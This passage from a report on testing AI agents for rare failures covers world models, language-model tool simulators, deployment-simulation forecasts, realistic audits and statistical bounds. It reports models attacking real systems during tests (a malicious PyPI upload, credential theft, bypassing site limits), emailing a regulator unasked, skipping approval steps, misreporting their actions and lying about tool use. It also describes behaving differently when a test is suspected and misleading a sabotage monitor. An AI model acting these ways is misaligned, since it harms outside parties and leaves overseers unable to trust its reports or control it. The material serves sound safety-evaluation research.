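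Another concern is that agents and world models often learn from similar data. In WorldArena, both learned from the same RoboTwin collection. If the collection contains few bottles at unusual angles, the agent is more likely to fail with such a bottle, and the world model is less likely to predict correctly what would happen. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of world-model safety that a simulated test is good evidence only if the simulator is sufficiently independent of the system it tests. A reliable agent has already learned to handle well-recorded conditions, so its remaining failures may occur mostly in conditions where both it and the world model had little data.

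This matters less if the surrogate only chooses tests, as in DreamTest. A predicted drop of 20 points could give a dangerous angle higher priority for testing, and the original simulator would then show the full drop. But the four models that predicted an improvement would give that angle lower priority.

A direct test of the inference is feasible with a physics simulator as the original environment:

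1. Take an agent that fails about once in 10,000 runs, and run it a million times. At 30 seconds a run, this takes about three and a half days on a hundred machines and should produce about 100 failures. Keep all of these runs out of the world model's training data.
2. Group the failures by cause, and pick 100 safe runs that came close to failing.
3. Restart the agent 50 times from each of the 200 starting points, in both the world model and the simulator. The repeated simulator runs show how often each failure recurs by chance.
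4. For each cause, compare how often the agent fails and whether it fails in the same way at the same stage. Use the safe runs to count false alarms.
5. Search the world model for failures of its own and rerun them in the simulator, to find boundaries that it has misplaced rather than lost.
6. Repeat all of this with earlier versions of the agent that fail once in 10, 100 and 1,000 runs.

The last step tests whether benchmarks built on common failures are a fair guide to rarer ones. They are, at least down to one in 10,000, if the world model reproduces about the same share of failures for every version of the agent. If the share falls as the agent improves, the benchmarks overstate how well the world model reproduces rare failures. The 10,000 world-model runs needed for each version are feasible, since WorldFailBench used more than 40,000 to compare failure types and stages.

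## Whether a language model can simulate the tools and services an agent uses

A physics simulator can run an agent a million times because simulated crashes do no damage. Agents that work in software seldom have a comparably safe environment, and testing them on live systems can cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an analysis of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to get into a fictional target machine and retrieve a secret. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. One model, Claude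 Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, involving six runs. That is about one run in 24,000, although the rate among runs that were actually online could be much higher. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company then built a classifier that blocks a model's action if the model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets online. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude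 had also submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. The company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

A developer in that position needs a stand-in for the web. A sandbox works well for code the developer owns, but nobody can make a private copy of a bank or of PyPI with all its users. Isolation can also fail, as it did in the four incidents. A tool simulator avoids both problems because the agent's commands go to a language model instead of the real service.

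### How a tool simulator works

Testing agents with tools simulated by a language model goes back to ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each time the agent issues a command, the simulating model receives a description of the tool and the record of the run so far, then writes a plausible reply. When the agent has finished, another model reads the whole record and scores the agent's safety and helpfulness.

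*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) used ToolEmu's 144 test cases, which cover nine types of risk and 36 sets of tools, including tools for bank accounts, medical records, door locks and traffic control. In each case, the user's request is harmless but leaves out something important. The paper used ToolEmu's adversarial mode, in which the simulator also receives a description of what the request leaves out and which actions would be risky, and it invents circumstances that make a mistake likely. For example, when the user asks the agent to delete an old backup, the simulator might list a folder containing two backups with nearly identical names.

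One study tested 12 models with and without an instruction to quit whenever they could not rule out harm. The instruction raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. With the instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score more than doubled.

This is reasonable evidence that the instruction helps, because every version of an agent faced the same adversarial simulator. It doesn't show how often the agents would make such mistakes in ordinary use. Importance sampling could correct for how often the simulator invents difficult circumstances, but only if the tester knew how likely each circumstance was with real tools, and nobody knows how often a real backup folder contains two confusing names. A tester could still confirm individual failures by building the invented folder in a sandbox, much as the Gemini team rebuilt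 its generated scenes with props.

### Right replies and wrong records

A simulator also has to keep track of what the agent has done. Liu and colleagues measured this in EnvSimBench with 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a fund manager's records or a login system. They ran each call in real code to get the correct reply and the resulting stored data. They then gave seven leading language models the stored data from before the call, the call and the tool's source code, and asked for the reply and a list of changes to the data. A model's reply counts as correct if its text matches exactly, and its list of changes counts as correct if applying it produces exactly the right stored data.

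When a call changed nothing, the models almost always left the data alone. When it changed something, they got the stored data right in only 10% to 23% of cases. Liu and colleagues also built a larger set, with 100 calls for each number of changes:

| Stored values that the call changes | Correct stored data (worst to best of seven models) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
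| 3 | 0–30% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–24% |
| 12 | 0–10% |

Letting the models reason before answering helped little. With reasoning, they were right on 19% to 25% of the original set's calls that changed something. A much smaller model that Liu and colleagues trained for the job did slightly better overall than any of the seven, but it too was nearly always wrong when a call changed five or more values.

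These errors are hard to notice. Among calls with three or more changes where the stored data came out wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply 50% to 64% of the time. The models also tended to leave out side effects. Suppose an agent mistakenly deletes a customer's account, which in the real software also cancels the customer's open orders. If the simulator replies "account deleted" but leaves the orders in place, it hides the most damaging part of the mistake, and a judge reading the transcript would find nothing wrong.

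Exact matching somewhat overstates the problem, because some stored values are times from the computer's clock, which no model could predict, and a wrong time seldom matters. But the benchmark is easier than a real test in one way, because each question starts from the correct data, while in a real test the simulator has to work from its own earlier output. If it correctly handles a call that makes two changes 39% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get through five such calls without an error only about 1% of the time.

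Simulators also report errors that the real tools would not. In one case, a call added three wildlife sightings to a database. The real code accepted them, but four of the models rejected them, three because they treated ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid and one because it treated the sightings as duplicates. False errors matter in safety tests because, as Williams and colleagues observe, unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave. A false error can therefore provoke misbehavior that would not have occurred with real software, while a simulator whose tools always work can hide misbehavior that real tool failures would provoke.

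### Letting code keep the records

One remedy is to have a language model write the simulator as a program instead of generating each reply directly. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, did this for personal applications such as Slack, Instagram and Lark (a workplace messaging and calendar service), which are hard to test on because every action is tied to someone's account. They opened test accounts and wrote valid calls by hand. A language model then altered those calls to make them fail, for example by omitting a required field or exceeding an allowed range. The team sent all the calls to the real services and recorded the replies. A language model used these records to write a Python program for each tool. Each program checks the call, updates a file of stored data and returns a reply. If the agent deletes a calendar event, the program removes it from the file, so the event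 stays deleted.

To check the programs, Wang and colleagues took 50 real calls to Lark, half of which had failed, and recreated the stored data as it was before each call. The programs matched Lark's result, success or failure, in 94% of cases. A simulator based only on the tools' documentation matched it in 58%, little better than the 50% expected from random guessing. It rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls and accepted 8 of the 25 invalid ones.

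With only 50 calls, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. The check also covers only the replies, not the data stored afterwards, where EnvSimBench found the worst errors. However, a program is much less likely than a language model to skip an update that is written into its code. The program's weakness is that it reproduces only the behaviour that the recorded calls revealed. If Lark behaves strangely when two people edit an event in the same second, and the recorded calls don't include such a case, the program will probably handle the edits without a problem. An agent that fails only in that situation will then pass the test.

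### Forecasting misbehaviour from past conversations

A tester also has to decide what users will ask for. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, take the requests from real use. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a user's message.
2. Have the new, unreleased model write the next response.
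3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Use a language model to grade every response for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses with that behaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real responses in the same way and compare.

They tested this on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Eleven of the 20 categories they tracked were harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result. They finalized the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. The table shows some of the best and worst of these forecasts, as rates per 100,000 responses.

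| Behaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast and real rates of model behaviors across three releases. The two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the typical forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, the real rate for a category of harmful content changed by at least half. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7.

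The correlation overstates how well the method forecasts, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every model. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecast and real rates is about 0.88, while reusing the previous model's rates gives about 0.87. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their method would beat reusing the old rates, but overall it did not (p = 0.66). It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. It was more useful in the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, coming closer than the old rate in 8 of them.

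The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low. A forecast that assumed no change would have been about three times too low.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own release. This ruled out changes in what users asked for, so any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the large errors came from that source. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The paper calls the large errors "tail errors", meaning errors in the worst forecasts, not in forecasts of rare events. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software used to run the model and the production version,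 and has since fixed it.

The error came from the surrounding software, which is encouraging for the method because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict users. It is less reassuring about surrogates, because the test used the real model and real conversations, and a software mismatch still hid most instances of a behaviour that occurs once in 3,000 responses. Williams and colleagues could measure the error only because the behaviour was common enough to count after release.

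### Why looking real is not enough

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chat because one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and had a newer model redo the last part of each one, with GPT-5.4 simulating the tools. They showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the real and simulated versions and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original session, the code, past tool replies and network access, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

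A simulator that never produces the dangerous event can leave a detector doing little better than guessing. Suppose a real tool exposes a password once in 10,000 sessions and the agent misuses it, while the simulated tool never exposes one and is otherwise perfect. Given pairs of one real and one simulated session, even an ideal detector could tell them apart only when the password appears, so it would be right 50.005% of the time. The tester would need around 100 million pairs for the difference from 50% to equal even one standard error. Conversely, a detector might always recognize a simulator that writes dates in an odd format, even if that simulator produces every failure correctly.

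The detector was also the same model as the simulator, so it may miss the simulator's mistakes. If GPT-5.4 lacks the information that a certain command also deletes hidden files, it will simulate the command wrongly and then fail to flag the error.

The original session helps most when the new agent does roughly what the old one did, because the simulator can copy or adapt the recorded replies. Williams and colleagues note that it helps less when the agent acts very differently. A rare failure may well begin that way, for instance with a command that no earlier agent tried. The simulator then has to rely on the code, if the command can run there, or invent a reply.

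A better check compares how often the same agent misbehaves with real and simulated tools. Williams and colleagues did this by having GPT-5.4 redo its own coding sessions. The rates were similar, though OpenAI says they were only just within the error bars. The check covers known kinds of misbehaviour that are common enough to measure.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

OpenAI doesn't expect deployment simulation to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and recommends using it alongside adversarial testing, not instead of it. Williams and colleagues expect it to miss a one-in-10-million catastrophe, which is fifty times rarer. They suggest oversampling risky conversations, as in importance sampling, but add that this would not help with risks from a new ability that the model has no reason to use in old conversations. For example, last month's chats would not show how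 a model uses a new ability to operate a bank account.

The simulation's accuracy depends on the choice of conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that outside auditors could also use. On average, the forecasts were within about a factor of three of the real rates. For the six categories most closely tied to work with tools, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. People in 2023 mostly chatted with the model, so the data contain few situations where those failures could occur.

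Testers can also replace the agent instead of the environment. Developers often have a less safe variant of a model, such as a copy from before safety training, which may fail in one run in ten when the finished model fails in one in a million. A tester can blend the two models' predictions for each next word, measure the failure rate at several blends where failures are common, and extend the trend to the finished model. If the rate falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% in equal steps toward the finished model, and three steps remain, the estimate is one in a million.

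This resembles the use of half-trained agents to predict the humanoid's falls, and it has a similar weakness because the less safe variant may fail differently from the finished model. If the variant leaks passwords openly and the finished model occasionally leaks them in a log file, the trend measures the open leaks and does little to predict the leaks in the log file. Extrapolating also means assuming that the trend stays straight where nobody has measured it. The method reduces the number of runs without making any of them safer, so an agent that uses tools would still need a sandbox or a simulator.

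### More realistic audits find different misbehaviour

Developers also use simulated tools to look for serious misconduct that ordinary conversations rarely prompt. In Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, one language model, the auditor, plays the user and all the tools, and tries to get the tested model to misbehave. The tested model often recognises that the situation is artificial. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make such audits more realistic. Before each move, the auditor drafts several versions of it, a copy of the tested model criticises them, and the auditor revises them. The copy then picks the version that looks most like real use.

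The researchers ran 149 scenarios on four models. To measure realism, they showed the tested model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and counted how often it ranked the audit as more realistic. Two other language models scored how concerning the tested model's behaviour was.

| Tested model | Audit ranked as more realistic: before | After | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
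| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The realistic audits were subtler, longer and more gradual than the originals for every model, but the models responded differently. Much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour in the original audits was drastic action that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It acted this way when the scenario combined clear evidence of wrongdoing, a blunt order to drop the matter and no human to turn to. The realistic audits never produced that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead.

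Sonnet 4.6 refused when the original audits made the harm explicit, but often went along when the realistic audits hid the same harm in routine work, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often gave in to a sympathetic user who pushed back. In long tasks, it also skipped approval steps and reported actions it had not taken. It had less opportunity to do so in the shorter audits.

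A developer who used only the original audits would therefore have worried too much about GPT-5.5 emailing regulators and too little about Sonnet 4.6 cooperating with disguised harm. No single correction to the failure rate would fix both errors, because even the direction of the error depends on the agent. The problem is otherwise the same as with a world model that gets the failure rate right for the wrong reasons.

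Part of the change may come from the audits drifting away from what they were meant to test. For GPT-5.5, the score for keeping to the intended scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. But its concerning behaviour also dropped in the audits that stayed on topic, so drift can't explain all of the change. All four models still ranked the real transcript as more realistic than the improved audit about three times out of four or more.

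When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar amount of computation on longer audits with several attempts, the worst attempt showed more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits but looked less like real use. A tester who wants as many leads as possible might prefer the longer audits, while one who wants to know what the model will do after release has more reason to choose the realistic ones.

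### When the agent recognises the test

A language model can infer from its surroundings that it is being tested and act differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A simulator can therefore return the correct reply to every command and still produce the wrong failure rate, if something else about the test reveals that it is a test.

Suppose an agent fails at a rate a when it takes its situation to be real and at a rate b when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share d of test runs and a share d′ of real ones, then

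failure rate in the test − failure rate in real use = (d − d′) × (b − a)

The error disappears if the agent is equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour. Suppose the agent fails once in 10,000 runs when it believes the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 99% of test runs and 5% of real ones, the test will make failures look 95 times rarer than they are.

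Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the runs from conventional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. This is a strong argument for starting from real conversations. However, a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat detection when asked as closer to an upper limit on awareness, and what a model says unprompted in its reasoning as a lower limit. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 made unprompted mentions of being tested for alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

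An average can still hide a large difference in rare, dangerous cases. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 gives the agent a chance to do serious harm, and the agent becomes suspicious in all of those conversations when they are simulated but in none when they are real. The 224,000 simulated conversations in that comparison would include about 22 such cases, which would raise the overall share of suspicious conversations by only 0.01 percentage points. This suspicion is plausible because an unguarded password or an easy chance to escape looks like something a tester would set up, and more realistic tool replies can't remove suspicion that comes from the situation itself.

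The formula also allows the opposite error, in which an agent behaves worse because it suspects a test. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the results carry over.

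But a model's statements about its surroundings are poor evidence of what drives its behaviour. Anthropic first said that the models in the incidents had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the simulation, but it later withdrew this explanation. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had called off its attack after identifying its target as real, but when researchers reran it, most of the new runs continued the attack.

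Mythos 5's repeated claim that nothing was real also misled one of the automated judges. This judge, a new Anthropic monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, accepted the claim and therefore missed the model's attack in the incident transcripts. In a simulated test the claim would be correct, so a judge has to assess what the agent's actions would have done to real systems, regardless of whether the agent says it is in a simulation.

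## What it takes to rule out failures the surrogate misses

Every kind of surrogate described so far, from Gaussian processes to tool simulators, rates some failing tests as safe. A developer who wants to claim that an agent fails less than once in a million runs has to show how rare these missed failures are. It helps to split the failure probability in two:

P(fail) = P(fail and the surrogate flags the test) + P(fail and the surrogate rates it safe)

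A tester can measure the rate of failures the surrogate flags with fairly few runs in the original environment, because the surrogate sorts millions of tests at little cost and the tester runs only a sample of the flagged ones in the original. If the surrogate flags one test in 1,000 and 1% of flagged tests fail, flagged failures occur once in 100,000 tests. Running the surrogate again gives no information about the failures it misses.

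### Three million runs, with or without a surrogate

Suppose the tester runs the original on n random tests that the surrogate rated safe, and none of them fails. If such tests fail at a rate p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, or about 3/n when p is small. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses it to decide how many runs an agent test needs. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million, about as many as the tester would need without a surrogate. If the surrogate flags 1% of all tests, using it saves only 1% of the runs.

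A smaller number of clean runs provides very little evidence about rare failures. Suppose a developer thinks an agent's failure rate is equally likely to be one in a million or half that. After 10,000 clean runs, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 49.9%. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean runs can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

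Choosing the tests cleverly doesn't help much either, unless the tester assumes something about where failures lie. Suppose the operating conditions are divided into a million equally likely regions, and the agent fails in exactly one. A campaign of n runs can enter at most n regions, so at least one region has no more than an n in a million chance of being tested. To be 95% sure of entering the failing region wherever it is, the tester needs at least 950,000 runs. The tester can use the surrogate's ratings to decide which regions to try first, but that saves runs only if the ratings help locate the failure the surrogate missed.

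### A precise estimate of the wrong number

Importance sampling doesn't avoid this problem, even though its estimate is unbiased and a defensive mixture adds some ordinary tests. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 tests, with 90% aimed at failures the surrogate predicts and 10% drawn from ordinary conditions. The predicted failures have a total probability of two in a million. The surrogate has missed another failure region with a probability of 10 in a million, so the true failure rate is 12 in a million.

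Only the 1,000 ordinary tests have a realistic chance of entering the missed region, and the chance that any of them does is about 1%. So about 99% of such studies estimate a failure rate of roughly two in a million, about a sixth of the true rate. In the other 1%, a test lands in the region and gets a weight of 10, because the tester sampled that region at a tenth of its natural rate. That test adds 10/10,000, or one in 1,000, and brings the estimate to more than 80 times the true rate.

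If a study never samples the failure region that the surrogate misses, its error estimate will not reveal the omission. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a system with one input X that follows a standard bell curve and two failure regions, one at each end. The tester knows only about the upper region and centres the sampling on its edge. Suppose the system fails when X is above 4.753, which happens once in a million runs, or below −4.265, which happens ten times in a million. With 10,000 tests, the tester would report a failure rate of one in a million, give or take about 2%, when the true rate is 11 in a million. Only about one test in 10¹⁹ would land in the lower region. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) explains that the results look exactly as they would if the failure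 region were smaller.

Published successes with few runs therefore rest on assumptions. In Renganathan and Booth's steel-shaft study, the estimate of 4.7 failures in a million was accurate, but at most about 300 of the 1,000 runs after the initial sample came from ordinary conditions. By the 3/n rule, 300 clean runs limit the rate of missed failures only to about 1%. The rest of the confidence comes from the Gaussian process's assumption that the shaft's score varies smoothly. That assumption is reasonable for a shaft, but testers have to ask which assumptions are reasonable for agents.

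### What smoothness and physics can buy

*Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) reviews methods that give an upper limit on the failure probability instead of a best guess. Some need only a fact about how the score behaves, and no surrogate.

One such fact is a limit on how fast the score can change. Suppose the gap between a car and a pedestrian changes by at most 10 centimetres for each km/h change in speed. If a run at 40 km/h leaves two metres to spare, the tester can clear every speed between 20 and 60 km/h. The tester divides the conditions into boxes, runs the original at the centre of each, and then clears the whole box, marks it as failing, or splits it into smaller boxes. The failure probability is at most the total probability of the boxes not yet cleared. In Bousquet's example with a single input, 32 runs gave an upper limit of 2.5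 in a thousand, when the true rate was 2.1 in a thousand.

The method becomes impractical with many inputs. With d inputs and n runs, the width of the remaining uncertainty shrinks in the worst case as n^(−1/(d−1)), so halving it takes 2^(d−1) times as many runs. That is four times as many for three inputs and about eight million times as many for the 24 settings in DreamTest's parking task. Original runs can refute the assumed limit on how fast the score changes, if two similar tests give very different scores, but they can't prove it. No useful limit exists when a small change decides whether a gripper catches a handle or misses it.

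Knowledge of physics can support a stronger assumption, that worse conditions never make a failing system safe. If a car can't stop in time on a wet road, it can't stop in time on ice. One safe run on ice therefore shows that the car is safe on every better surface, provided no other condition gets worse. With this assumption, 200 runs were enough for a guaranteed upper limit of two in 10,000 on a problem with three inputs and a true failure rate of one in 10,000. Two hundred random runs without a failure would give a limit of 150 in 10,000. But with six inputs and a true rate of one in 1,000, 300 runs gave a limit of 12 in 1,000, slightly worse than the ten in 1,000 from 300 random runs without a failure.

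Arief and colleagues use the same assumption in importance sampling. They train a neural network to recognise failures, then enlarge its predicted failure region until every test outside it is known to be safe because a harsher test was safe. The tester estimates the probability that a test falls in the enlarged region, so a poor network makes the estimate too high, but not too low.

A tester can check the assumption that an agent that passes a harsh test will also pass milder ones by looking for counterexamples. These are rare for brakes and steel beams but could easily occur with learned agents. For example, a driving policy might slow down in thick fog but keep its speed in light mist, and then hit a cyclist only in the mist.

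### Failures that take several steps

Some failures can happen only if several things go wrong in order. For example, an agent might delete the wrong customer's records only if it first selects the wrong account and then ignores a warning. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many clean tests are needed to rule out such a sequence. The calculation is meant for tests of dangerous abilities in which an agent has to pass a series of milestones, and the tester starts it from a prepared state just before each one.

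Testing each step separately can greatly reduce the number of tests. If the failure requires two steps, its probability in a single attempt is p₁p₂, the product of the steps' probabilities. For this product to exceed one in a million, at least one of the two probabilities must exceed one in 1,000. In that case, 1,500 tests of each step would probably reveal at least one of the steps. So about 3,000 tests replace three million. With three steps, 300 tests in total are enough. This version of the calculation requires that no step occurs in any of its tests, so it doesn't apply if the agent often selects the wrong account.

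The limit also depends on how much progress the agent keeps after a failed attempt. Suppose a task has four steps, each with ten clean tests. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, these tests support, with 97.5% confidence, a limit of 1% on the chance that the agent completes the task in up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the tests support the same limit for only up to ten attempts.

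The weak point is the assumption that, whatever has happened earlier in a run, the agent is no more likely to take a step than it was in the prepared tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption. It fails when the steps share a cause. Suppose a failure requires two wrong steps, and the agent takes both in the one session out of 1,000 where it misunderstands its instructions. Tested separately, each step occurs once in 1,000 sessions, so multiplying the rates gives one in a million, but the true rate of the complete failure is one in 1,000. To look for shared causes, a tester can wait for the first step to occur naturally in full-length runs, then compare how often the second follows with how often it occurs from a prepared state. If the first step is rare, this comparison also takes many runs, though the surrogate can help find runs where that step occurs.

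### Surrogates biased towards caution

Another way to avoid missed failures is to lower the surrogate's safety scores. After training the surrogate, the tester runs n new random tests on both it and the original, finds the largest amount by which the surrogate overstated safety on any of them, and subtracts that amount from all the surrogate's scores. The surrogate's adjusted score is then no higher than the original's on every test in the sample.

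For other tests the guarantee is statistical. Bousquet uses a published inequality to show that about 8,280 runs are needed for 99% confidence that the surrogate overstates safety on at most 1% of tests. A simpler argument reduces this to about 460 runs. The shift depends only on the largest of n independent errors, so the chance that more than a share p of all tests have a larger error is (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the clean-run calculation. For a share of one in a million, 95% confidence again requires three million runs.

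The shift can still make an estimate more cautious in practice, but it is not reliable. Bousquet tested it with small neural networks on problems with two to five inputs, accepting only networks that predicted the score well. The supposed upper limits were below the true failure probability in 8% to 34% of trials. In the worst case, which had four inputs and a true failure rate of one in 1,000, the average limit was about six times too high, but a third of the individual limits were too low. The results got worse as failures became rarer, and the tests included no failure rates below one in 1,000.

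Engineers sometimes add a margin of caution by using the buffered probability of failure, which Chaudhuri and Willcox describe. It is the share of all outcomes that fall in the largest group of worst outcomes whose average severity still reaches the failure threshold, so it includes some near misses. If severity follows a bell curve and the failure rate is one in a million, the buffered figure is about 2.7 in a million. This protects against small errors near the threshold, but not against a failure that the surrogate places far below it, because that test never enters the group.

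### Uncertainty estimates as warnings

If a surrogate's uncertainty estimates were accurate, the "safe" region would be much easier to check, since the tester could send every doubtful test to the original. The usual way to estimate uncertainty is to train several copies of the model, called an ensemble, from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where training data is plentiful and can differ where it is missing, so disagreement is a sign of unfamiliar conditions. However, copies trained on the same data can also share a mistake. In Singh's audit, disagreement ranked errors well, but the error margins based on it were far too narrow.

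Conformal prediction can correct the size of such margins. The tester takes n calibration runs that the surrogate did not train on, measures its error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a margin that a new error exceeds at most a share α of the time, the tester uses the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 calibration runs and α = 1%, this is the 990th smallest error. If the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any place among the 1,000, so it exceeds the 990th smallest at most 1% of the time. This argument uses only the ranks of the errors, so it holds for any surrogate, however bad, though a bad one gets wide margins.

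The guarantee does not cover rare failures, for three reasons. First, it is an average over all tests. If it allows the margin to be too narrow on 1% of runs, that is 10,000 runs in a million. For an agent that fails once in a million runs, the margin could be too narrow on every failure and the guarantee would still hold. Second, *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) explains that the margin becomes infinite when the allowed error rate α is below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration runs. A finite margin at an error rate of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 calibration runs. Third, the new test has to resemble the calibration runs. This excludes tests picked by a search for failures, and may exclude a new version of the agent.

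Pasche and colleagues get finite margins from less data by fitting a standard curve for extreme values to the largest calibration errors and extending it. According to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), the margins' coverage is guaranteed only under certain assumptions and as the amount of data grows without limit. Pasche and colleagues use the method to forecast floods, where the very largest errors plausibly follow the same pattern as other large ones. An agent that fails through a mechanism missing from the calibration runs would break that pattern.

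Conformal margins are more useful for everyday decisions, where being wrong 5% of the time may be acceptable. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) applies them to a choice between two policies that a world model has compared. The developer adopts the new policy only where its predicted advantage exceeds the margin for the world model's error, and sends the other promising cases for verification.

Testers can check a world model's uncertainty by comparing its predictions with recordings. For *DriveOddsBench*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 11 video models generate 16 continuations of each of 200 recorded driving scenes. They measured quantities such as the distance to the car ahead in both the generated videos and the recordings. If a model gets the odds right, the real value is equally likely to take any of the 17 ranks when sorted with the 16 generated values, so it should fall outside their range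 in two cases out of 17, or 11.8%. The real value fell outside the range in 28% of cases for the best model and 61% for the worst. In one scene, the car ahead braked in the recording but not in any of the 16 continuations.

Failing this test is a clear warning, but a pass is only weak reassurance because a forecast drawn at random from everything that happens on the road, regardless of the scene, would also pass. With 16 continuations per scene, the test also can't check the odds of outcomes much rarer than one in 17.

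### What safety filters do with the unknown

Robot engineers already use these warnings to prevent accidents. A safety filter checks the actions a policy proposes and replaces any that a world model predicts will lead to failure. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how an ordinary filter can go wrong. They trained a world model of a simulated car on data in which the car never entered a forbidden zone. The model predicted that a car driving into the zone would jump to a safe place, so the filter would have let the car drive in.

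The proposed remedy is to treat unfamiliar predictions as failures. An ensemble measures how unfamiliar each predicted step is, separately from ordinary randomness, and conformal prediction sets the threshold above which a step counts as a failure. In a related test with no failures in the training data, a filter built this way recognised 95% of the unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% with a looser one.

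The team also tried the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The arm failed in 41% of trials without a filter, 30% with an ordinary filter and 20% with the new one. But the new filter overrode the policy about five times as often as the ordinary one, and 8% of trials ran out of time, up from 1%.

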